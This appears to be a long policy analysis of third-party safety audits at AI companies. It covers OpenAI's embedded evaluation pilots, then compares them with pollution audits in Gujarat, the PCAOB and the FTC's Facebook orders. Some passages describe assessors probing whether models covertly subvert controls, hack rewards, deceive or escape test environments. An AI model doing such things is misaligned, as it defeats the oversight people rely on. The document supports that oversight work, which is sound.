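*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September OpenAI asked assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. Assessors would judge whether the evidence held up and whether staff had followed the conditions in the safety case. They would also test safeguards with grey-box access. OpenAI would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

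On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The company said the work also supported its commitments under the White House accord.

Apollo Research has the widest task. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. It will check whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.

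METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well, which sometimes teaches it to cheat. METR can question versions of the model saved during the run, read records of the model's attempts, and check what the monitors flagged. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second, broader test of the monitors, but they haven't agreed on its scope.

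Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess how well OpenAI's own evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended). If these evaluations are poor, a favourable result is of little use in deciding whether to release a model. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

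Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

The tables show the arrangements at both companies as of early December 2026.

| Company | Assessor | Team | Duration | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
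| Anthropic | METR | Six people | Not reported | How serious are the risks from Anthropic's models and practices? |
| Anthropic | Accenture (Faculty) | Not reported | Investment planned over five years | Are the models aligned, and do the safeguards work? |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Not reported | Not reported | Is the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report sound? |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people | Four months | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? |
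| OpenAI | METR | Not reported | Not reported | How did models misbehave in the largest training run, and what did OpenAI miss? |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Not reported | Six weeks from early December | Do OpenAI's alignment evaluations catch bad behaviour? |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Not reported | Not reported | What do a model's internals show during training? |

| Assessor | Access to staff | What the company can remove | Payment | Publication |
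| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Staff may talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Narrow categories under the October terms; any non-public information in the November assessment | METR planned to use its own funds | METR publishes its assessments; Anthropic has no veto |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Direct contact planned | Not reported | Anthropic pays | Not reported |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not reported | Anthropic must approve publication | Not reported | A pilot review so far |
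| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Not reported | Two reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Not reported | Confidential information | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | A report on released models |
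| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | Confidential information | Not reported | Findings as the work goes on |

The details on payment at Anthropic come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, which also reports that Anthropic would like pooled or government funding to replace its own in the long term.

### What critics say about the OpenAI pilots

Critics mostly welcomed the choice of assessors but objected to the terms they worked under. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI staff's Slack messages.

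Under Apollo Research's terms, for example, OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. In the earlier example, an engineer knew that someone had left three tests off the list given to the auditor. At OpenAI, that engineer would have to raise the matter with an outsider who must then tell the company, and many people in that position would probably keep quiet.

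Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, since an engineer may be wrong about why a colleague switched off a filter. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This right is valuable because the public could learn something from a series of refusals.

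The lack of access to Slack matters for a similar reason. Staff messages are a good second source for finding unlogged events, because an engineer who bypasses a control may mention it to a colleague without recording it anywhere else.

OpenAI can also refuse access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable. These reasons are hard to tell apart from outside, since a record of how a model escaped its test environment could be both embarrassing and a real security risk. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

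Critics also object to how little METR will examine. In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour at a developer, including past incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. It wanted evaluators to have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than this proposal. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, quoted by thezvi, called the agreed scope extremely narrow, though he considered the four collaborations a reasonable first step.

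According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the main task of an embedded evaluator. This is the strongest of the objections because OpenAI itself asked in September for assessors who would check whether staff followed the conditions of its safety cases. Transluce will see safety case documentation, but it will assess whether the evaluations are good, which it could do without finding out whether anyone acted on the results.

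OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to the tools and models that matter most for "key, relevant and timely safety claims".

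This defence has some merit. In the pilot test of OpenAI's monitoring, two people worked for three weeks under constant escort and still found serious defects. Assessors with narrow access can show that a particular control is broken, but they can't show that the controls nobody examined are sound. AI companies also worry that evaluators will take their secrets to competitors, and OpenAI's protocols include rules on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. But Anthropic has the same competitors and still gave six METR employees much wider access, so OpenAI could probably have allowed more.

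Altman had promised employee-like access, but Transluce says OpenAI did not provide it. The two organizations intend to follow up the pilots in early 2027 with a longer assessment, broader access and information on how evaluation results affect decisions to release a model.

### The dismissed researchers

Before it announced the pilots, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. They included Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the break-in.

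OpenAI said it dismissed the researchers over what thezvi summarises as "some form of inappropriate sharing of information" during an outside collaboration on safety. He does not take a position on whether the dismissals were justified. If the researchers gave outsiders material that OpenAI had not agreed to share, the company had a legitimate complaint, because no company can open its systems to assessors if each employee decides alone what to hand over.

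All three researchers argue that the terms of the pilots make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Balesni wrote that in the week he left OpenAI, outside auditors were negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and said that nobody had a good answer. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". As former employees, the three know the company well, but they also have a personal dispute with it.

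Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he tends to see such cases from the employee's side. Even if OpenAI was right about all three dismissals, they may discourage other staff from speaking openly. Employees who talk to an assessor now have to guess what they may share, knowing that three colleagues lost their jobs over sharing deemed inappropriate. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell assessors. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR like colleagues is close to such a rule.

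### Which reports go to a board committee

Transluce's assessment comes closest to the reporting line in the accord. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The directors should then learn about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Transluce can't publish those results. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee, and raise concerns with the committee directly if that isn't enough.

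It is unclear what the directors received from the earlier work at OpenAI. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but it is not publicly known whether the outside investigators met its members. The 61-page report on the monitoring system went to "OpenAI", which could mean the engineers who run the monitor, the committee, or both. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who can fix a problem quickly but can't stop a release if managers disagree with them.

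Anthropic had not announced a board committee for AI safety by early December, so METR had no such committee to report to. Anthropic's directors can read what METR publishes, but they would need the unredacted version of the November assessment to judge the evidence behind it. It is not publicly known whether they have asked for it.

Transluce's six weeks should end in mid-January 2027, about two weeks before the six companies' target date for a board committee to meet. Apollo Research's four months will run well past that date.

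## Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

An auditor paid by a company can still report truthfully if the company cannot choose, reward or dismiss it based on its findings, and if someone else rechecks part of its work. The best evidence for this comes from audits of polluting factories in India. The White House accord guarantees neither condition, since each company hires its own auditor and no one is required to recheck the work.

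### Four sources of bias

Suppose an AI company pays $1 million a year for its audit, and the auditor hopes to keep the contract for five years. Reporting in the first year that the network filter was off in three of forty tests could cost the auditor $4 million in future income. The auditor loses nothing by softening the finding unless someone discovers it, and a reputation for leniency may attract other clients. These incentives can affect even an honest auditor, because people who depend on a client find it easy to believe that the client's lapses were harmless.

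**Consulting.** An auditor who also sells advice to the company can lose that income too, and may be judging their own work. Desai gives the example of an assessor who helped design the controls under review. Anthropic's choice of Accenture raises a similar concern. In December 2025, the two companies set up a joint business group to bring Claude models to large companies, so Accenture earns more if customers trust the models it evaluates.

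Assessors and AI companies recruit from the same small group of researchers, and an auditor who hopes to work for a company later has a reason not to offend it. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who dealt with outside investigators for OpenAI, had previously worked for the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Such moves also spread knowledge, and an auditor who used to work at a company may know where it keeps records that make it look bad.

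Even unpaid assessors like METR and Transluce need a company's permission to see anything that isn't public. An assessor that loses access has less to publish, and may then struggle to recruit staff or raise donations. OpenAI invited METR back after METR's critical review of OpenAI's monitoring system, but for a narrower study than METR had proposed. Outsiders can't tell whether the criticism contributed to the narrower scope.

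### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrialised state in western India, to test what happens when a company loses control over its auditor (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to both the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

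But the plants still chose and paid their auditors. Plants in the study paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the results.

The researchers took all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to the audit rule. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years and changed four things:

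1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

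Towards the end of the study, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare the honesty of the two groups.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pollution readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that back-checks placed just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

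Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for dust, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants in the new system than in the old one. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

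About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system inflate the average effect, and limiting their influence shrinks it by a third to a half.

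### Which part of the reform worked?

Random assignment, central payment and back-checks were introduced together, and the sample was too small to test them separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part needs the others. If a plant can still choose its auditor, the auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when a central fund pays. If nobody repeats the readings, an assigned auditor can take a bribe. If the fee is too low, even an honest auditor can't afford to do the work.

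Accuracy pay began a year after the rest of the reform, so there is some separate evidence on its effect. When it began, reported pollution jumped at plants in the new system but not at the others. That suggests accuracy pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so something else might have changed at the start of the second year. An AI company that adopts only one part of the reform, such as paying its auditor through a fund, can't assume it will get the same result.

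Auditors under the old system in Gujarat also sent their reports to an outside body with real power, and they still falsified many of them. The accord's reporting line may therefore not be enough to keep auditors honest.

Some of the reform would carry over to AI quite easily. A second team could draw a new sample from the same three months of tests and check whether the filter was on. A judgement that a monitor is good enough would be harder to recheck, because two competent auditors may reasonably disagree.

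The effect on behaviour is less likely to carry over, because audit reports under the accord go to directors, who may do nothing with them. In Gujarat, a truthful report could lead to a severe penalty, since the regulator had cut off power or water to about one in ten of the plants in the year before the experiment.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The United States began inspecting auditors after the December 2001 collapse of Enron, which had hidden debts and inflated its profits. Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Three of the four sources of bias were present. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron's chief accounting officer had previously worked at Andersen. When an accounting specialist at Andersen objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him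 off the account.

In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client. They kept it, noting that its fees might reach $100 million a year. Later that year, as investigators examined Enron, Andersen employees destroyed large numbers of documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then the firm had lost its clients and effectively ceased to exist.

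In 2001, when large US audit firms reviewed one another's work, Deloitte reviewed Andersen and gave it a favourable report. AI companies and assessors could easily repeat this mistake, because a few organisations that know each other well and may need each other's approval next year have little reason to be harsh.

Congress replaced this system with the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation that registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects them and can fine or bar them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget. Each year the PCAOB inspects every firm that audits more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors choose some audits, read the auditors' files and check whether the evidence supports the opinion.

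### Does inspecting auditors make them better?

Inspections began for all US auditors at about the same time, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, studied foreign companies listed in the United States. Their auditors are supposed to accept PCAOB inspections, but some governments kept inspectors out, which created a comparison group.

Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect reported more material weaknesses, and more often warned that a client might not survive, than auditors in countries whose governments kept inspectors out. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups of auditors had looked alike before inspections began, so the difference probably arose afterward. But other conditions may have changed differently in the countries that kept inspectors out, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment.

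Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox studied audits of internal controls, which are closer to what the accord requires, in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017). In 2010, amid concern over unreported weaknesses like those in Rice and Weber's study, the PCAOB told its inspectors to examine these audits more closely. DeFond and Lennox found that audit firms with more inspection failures went on to issue more adverse opinions on controls, including to clients whose accounts were wrong. These firms also charged higher fees, presumably because they did more work.

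### The PCAOB's recent results

The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these deficiency rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
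| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all inspected firms, large and small, the rate was 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). An auditor can sign correct accounts without having checked them properly, so these figures don't show how many companies' accounts were wrong. Inspectors also pick most audits because they look risky, so the failure rate across all audits is probably lower. Still, an established profession with detailed standards, licences and regular inspections failed often. A new group of AI auditors with none of these will probably do worse at first.

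The sharp improvement in 2025 may not be real. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, puts the odds of the Big Four improving so much by chance at 1 in 14,000. Either the audits got better or something about the inspections changed.

Kramer is suspicious of the inspection reports. The PCAOB gave all four the same date in 2025, but in 2026 the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July. Firms can contest findings before publication, so he thinks the PCAOB's board or, less probably, the SEC may have removed some. He also points out that the PCAOB's chairman, the chairman's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, the firm whose results improved most sharply, and asks whether they stayed out of decisions about EY's report.

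Kramer admits that this is speculation, because the law keeps the process confidential. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But the public can't tell whether the auditor improved or the inspector became more lenient, which is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the PCAOB for AI.

The PCAOB has also lost some of its independence from politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a provision to abolish it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) approved a 9.4 percent budget cut, to $362.1 million. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the PCAOB then approved a further cut for 2027, which still needed the SEC's consent as of 23 November 2026.

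Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that inspectors will also look less at individual audits and more at each audit firm's own system for controlling quality. In the filter example, this would be like checking whether the auditor has a good policy on sampling instead of drawing the sample again. The PCAOB also proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to assess their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

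*SEC, PCAOB Auditor Enforcement Plummeted In 2025* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that enforcement weakened in 2025, when fines for auditors fell sharply. But the PCAOB created five specialist enforcement units in November 2026, so it hasn't given up on punishing misconduct.

### Remedies for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues recommend safeguards for AI auditors: disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms, cooling-off periods, accreditation and a body that oversees the auditors. They also want an urgent search for payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

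The six companies could pay into a fund that hires auditors at fixed rates. The PCAOB gets its money similarly, through a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, so no company can withhold its share after a bad inspection. A voluntary fund would be weaker because a company could leave it. The companies could also jointly underfund it if they controlled its budget. Donations can replace fees, as they do at METR, but then the auditor depends on donors, who may have strong views about AI.

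An outside body could choose each company's auditor from an approved list. This deals most directly with the main conflict of interest, because auditors can't win work by being lenient if the client doesn't choose them. A company might reasonably object to an auditor who also advises a competitor, so it could be allowed to reject an auditor for a stated reason, but not to choose the replacement.

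**Rotation.** Three former SEC chairmen supported a rule that would have made listed companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress required only the partners in charge of an audit to rotate. Rotation limits how close an auditor and a client can become, but Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit and most clients still looked cleaner in their audits than they were. A new auditor also needs months to learn how an AI company works, and the higher assurance levels assume an audit lasting years. A single fixed term of perhaps four years, with no early dismissal and no renewal, would probably work better. The auditor would have time to learn the systems and nothing to gain from pleasing the client.

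**Cooling-off periods.** Sarbanes-Oxley bars a firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top finance officers worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions, so that a company's former employees don't immediately audit their old colleagues either. AI changes quickly, so people's technical knowledge would be out of date after a long wait. A shorter ban limited to the company concerned would remove most of the temptation to go easy on it.

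Publishing an auditor's fees, consulting work and former employers is easy, but readers learn only that a bias may exist, not how large it is. Standard contract terms would do more to reduce auditors' dependence on the company for access. If every auditor had the same right to see logs and publish findings, a company couldn't reward a lenient one with better access.

**Accreditation.** Some of the most vocal supporters of rules for auditors sell audits themselves. Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of assessors' work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms would benefit if accreditation kept cheaper or newer competitors out.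 Sullivan's argument is still good, because the going price in Gujarat didn't cover an honest audit. But Gujarat's auditors had certificates too, so accreditation does little unless someone checks the work afterwards.

**A body that oversees auditors.** Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The studies of PCAOB inspections suggest that this would help. California has started more modestly, with a registry of AI auditors. Whatever form the body takes, it should repeat some audit tests itself, publish the results by auditor, and have a budget that neither the companies nor a hostile administration can easily cut. The PCAOB publishes its results by auditor, but it has been losing its capacity to repeat audit tests.

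### Are there enough qualified auditors?

Few people can judge whether a frontier model is hiding its intentions, and many of them have worked for an AI company, want to, or have friends at one. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties could leave only auditors who lack the expertise to make that judgment.

Politics may further shrink the pool of evaluators. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials distrusted many safety evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. An evaluator's beliefs can bias a report just as a client's fees can, though usually in the opposite direction. But excluding people for their beliefs would remove many of the most experienced evaluators.

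A shortage of auditors also makes rules harder to enforce. Andersen's collapse left only four very large audit firms, which gives regulators a reason not to close another. If only three or four teams can assess a frontier model, an overseer will hesitate to ban one of them even for serious misconduct.

But much of an audit doesn't require rare skills. Thousands of ordinary auditors can check whether a filter was on, whether someone approved access to the model weights, or how long an engineer took to report an alarm. Strict independence rules for this work would exclude few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors when no single organisation has all the expertise. An accounting or security firm with no other business at the company could lead the audit and bring in specialists for the tests that need them.

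The specialists could work under looser rules at first if they disclose their ties and a second team repeats part of their work. That team could come from a university or a government institute that doesn't compete for the same contracts. In Gujarat, similarly, the engineering colleges that did the back-checks weren't allowed to audit those plants.

Better terms may also attract more auditors. In both years of the Gujarat experiment, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it could use, even though it checked their work more closely, because it paid them enough to do the job properly. Those auditors were already trained, but a new specialist in AI safety may need years of training. AI companies can also outbid almost any auditor for researchers, so a fund that pays ordinary audit rates would probably lose its best people to the companies they examine.

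## What happened when Facebook had to accept the same structure?

Facebook, now Meta, has had a structure much like the accord's since 2020, but under a binding federal order. An outside assessor checks its privacy controls and meets with an independent board committee every quarter. In its first report, the assessor found substantial weaknesses. An earlier assessor, working under a looser order and without such a committee, had given the company favourable reports.

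### The 2012 order and PwC's assessments

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Facebook of telling users that their information was private and then sharing it. The law did not let the agency seek a fine for that conduct (FTC, 2012), but Facebook would face fines if it broke the order that settled the case.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) required Facebook to run a privacy program with controls for foreseeable risks. An independent professional had to assess the controls after six months and then every two years for 20 years. The FTC could reject Facebook's choice of assessor. Facebook had to send the FTC the first assessment, but later ones only on request.

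Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC. Fortune (2019) reports that PwC concluded in all three assessments published by then that the program was working.

In 2014, a researcher's personality quiz on Facebook collected data on as many as 87 million people. Most had never taken the quiz but had a friend who did. The researcher passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting company. Facebook found out in late 2015, and it became a public scandal in March 2018.

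PwC's assessment periods ran from February to February. Much of the collection fell in the period ending in 2015, and Facebook's discovery fell in the period ending in 2017. For the later period, PwC found that the controls worked with "sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of privacy, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018).

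### How Facebook could pass

PwC (2015) examined a statement by Facebook's managers that the privacy program was in place and working, "based on Company-specific criteria". PwC did not set out to find every misuse of data. Facebook (2015) told the FTC that the program consisted of nine assertions and 61 supporting controls.

Criteria like these can miss a badly designed control. At the time of the quiz, Facebook let apps collect data about a user's friends and relied heavily on developers' promises not to pass it on. Suppose the control is that every developer must accept Facebook's terms. A dishonest developer can satisfy it by accepting them, so an assessor who checks only for acceptance will find no exceptions. The assessor has to test the control's design to notice that nothing stops a developer who lies.

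The evidence was also limited. PwC (2017) described its procedures as inquiry, observation, and inspection or examination. It did not mention independently repeating the control, which the PCAOB ranks above all three.

MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook's practices were A-OK* (2018) notes that it was unclear whether anyone had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. PwC may therefore have assessed Facebook's controls without knowing about their most important failure. If it did know, it apparently decided that the failure did not change its conclusion, which would be worse.

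PwC excluded from its assessment companies that Facebook had bought but ran independently. This gap doesn't explain the Cambridge Analytica case, because the quiz ran on Facebook itself. After both the 2015 and the 2017 assessments, the FTC wrote to Facebook to ask how PwC had dealt with acquisitions. In 2015, PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and offered to speak to the FTC's staff if that would help.

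The order's wording made it awkward to give Facebook a bad report. Each assessment had to "certify" that the controls were effective, and the order had no instructions for an assessor who found that they weren't. An assessor who refused to certify them would in effect have told a paying client that it was breaking a federal order.

In 2019 the government alleged that Facebook had failed to maintain a privacy program reasonably designed to address privacy risks. PwC had repeatedly concluded nearly the opposite about the same program. Facebook settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided who was right.

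### The order of 2020

Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) called it by far the largest penalty ever won on the FTC's behalf. The court approved the settlement in April 2020, and the FTC then replaced the 2012 order with a much stricter one. Two of the five commissioners dissented.

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) covers most of the points that the accord leaves open:

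| Matter | The 2020 order | The accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the assessor | Facebook chooses; the board's privacy committee and the FTC must approve | Each company hires its own |
| Dismissing the assessor | Needs a majority of the privacy committee | No rule |
| Meetings with the committee | At least quarterly, partly without managers | No schedule |
| Committee members | Independent directors who understand privacy and compliance | "Independent" directors, with no definition |
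| Evidence | No finding may rest mainly on managers' statements | No rule |
| Access | Everything relevant, unless Facebook can reasonably claim legal privilege | No rule |
| Incidents | Facebook must report certain incidents to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of confirming them | No rule |
| Who gets the report | Facebook must send it to the FTC within ten days | The board committee |
| Chief executive | Certifies compliance to the FTC every quarter and every year | No certification |
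| Penalty for a breach | Fines | None |

Facebook had to write an unusual protection for the privacy committee's members into its corporate charter. Shareholders can remove a member for doing the committee's work in good faith, or on a pretext, only with two-thirds of the votes. Zuckerberg holds roughly 61 percent, so he can't do it alone.

The clause covers only removal, so a member can still lose the seat at an ordinary election of directors. A separate committee of independent directors decides whom the board may nominate, which makes it harder for Zuckerberg to replace a critic quietly. But his votes also elect the members of that committee, so these rules protect a member better against sudden dismissal than against a gradual change in the board.

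The committee must also approve the chief privacy officer for product, who runs the privacy program, and Facebook can dismiss that officer only if a majority of the committee agrees. The accord has no similar protection for the head of the internal safety team, who could lose the job for telling directors about a broken filter.

The incident rule addresses the uncertainty about what PwC knew. If Facebook confirms that an outside app developer has misused the data of at least 500 users, it must tell both the assessor and the FTC, and update them every 30 days until it has finished investigating and fixing the problem. An AI company could easily put a similar rule in its auditor's contract, with a much shorter deadline for a model that escapes from a test.

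The assessor must also give the FTC any document behind an assessment if the agency asks. It can't refuse on the grounds that the document is confidential, contains trade secrets or is legally privileged. This is better than the redactions at Anthropic and OpenAI, because somebody outside the company can check the evidence without publishing it.

Zuckerberg must sign the chief executive's certifications himself. According to the FTC (2019), a false certification can bring civil and criminal penalties for the signer. But the order lets him rely on what he personally knows, on statements from staff and on certain internal reports, so he can sign a false certification in good faith if his staff mislead him. The requirement still gives him a reason to ask questions before he signs.

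### What the new assessor found

Facebook hired Protiviti, a consulting firm, as its assessor. In May 2020 Facebook named directors Nancy Killefer, Peggy Alford and Robert Kimmitt to the privacy committee, with Killefer as chair.

Protiviti's first assessment covered the six months from late October 2020. Its report ran to more than 230 pages, and Swift obtained a redacted summary for *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (2021). Protiviti concluded that the foundations of an effective program were in place but that "substantial additional work" was necessary. It also thought Facebook had moved too slowly in some areas.

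The wording of the order probably explains part of the difference between Protiviti's report and PwC's. PwC had to certify that the controls were effective, whereas Protiviti had to identify "any gaps or weaknesses" and explain why its evidence was sufficient. Facebook had also rebuilt its privacy program from scratch, so Protiviti was assessing an immature program. Protiviti's harsher report therefore does not prove that it was the better assessor.

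Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for product, sent the report to the FTC with his own letter. In the letter, Facebook (2021) emphasised "extensive investments" and "meaningful progress", and described the order as a turning point for the company. The letter also mentioned gaps and weaknesses, but a director who read only the letter would have had a much more favourable impression than one who read Protiviti's summary.

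The directors could learn more than what was in the letter. According to Protti, the committee met Protiviti four times during the six months, and its chair had further contact in between. The federal order required the committee to spend part of each quarterly meeting with the assessor without managers present. But Protiviti (2021) addressed its summary to Protti, the manager whose program it had examined, and only copied in the committee.

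Outsiders could learn little from the released report because Facebook and the FTC had blacked out the specific weaknesses, the planned remedies and even the number of privacy staff. Swift attributes the redactions to a 2019 Supreme Court decision that makes it hard for an agency to release information that a company treats as confidential.

### The FTC's case against Meta since 2023

When the FTC approved the settlement, its majority wrote that, with the overlapping checks in place, any deviations "likely will be detected and remedied quickly" (FTC, 2019). Protiviti did find problems quickly, but the FTC took another 22 months to act on them publicly.

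In May 2023 the FTC ordered Meta to show cause why the agency should not tighten the order again. Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three* (2023) quotes the agency's view that the worst deficiencies and the "sheer number" of gaps posed "substantial risks to the public". The FTC also accused Meta of misleading parents about a messaging app for children, and of misleading users about what app developers could see.

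The proposed changes would ban Meta from making money from minors' data and give the assessor a much larger role. Meta would not be allowed to release a new or modified product until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps. *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023), a critical legal commentary, argues that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches".

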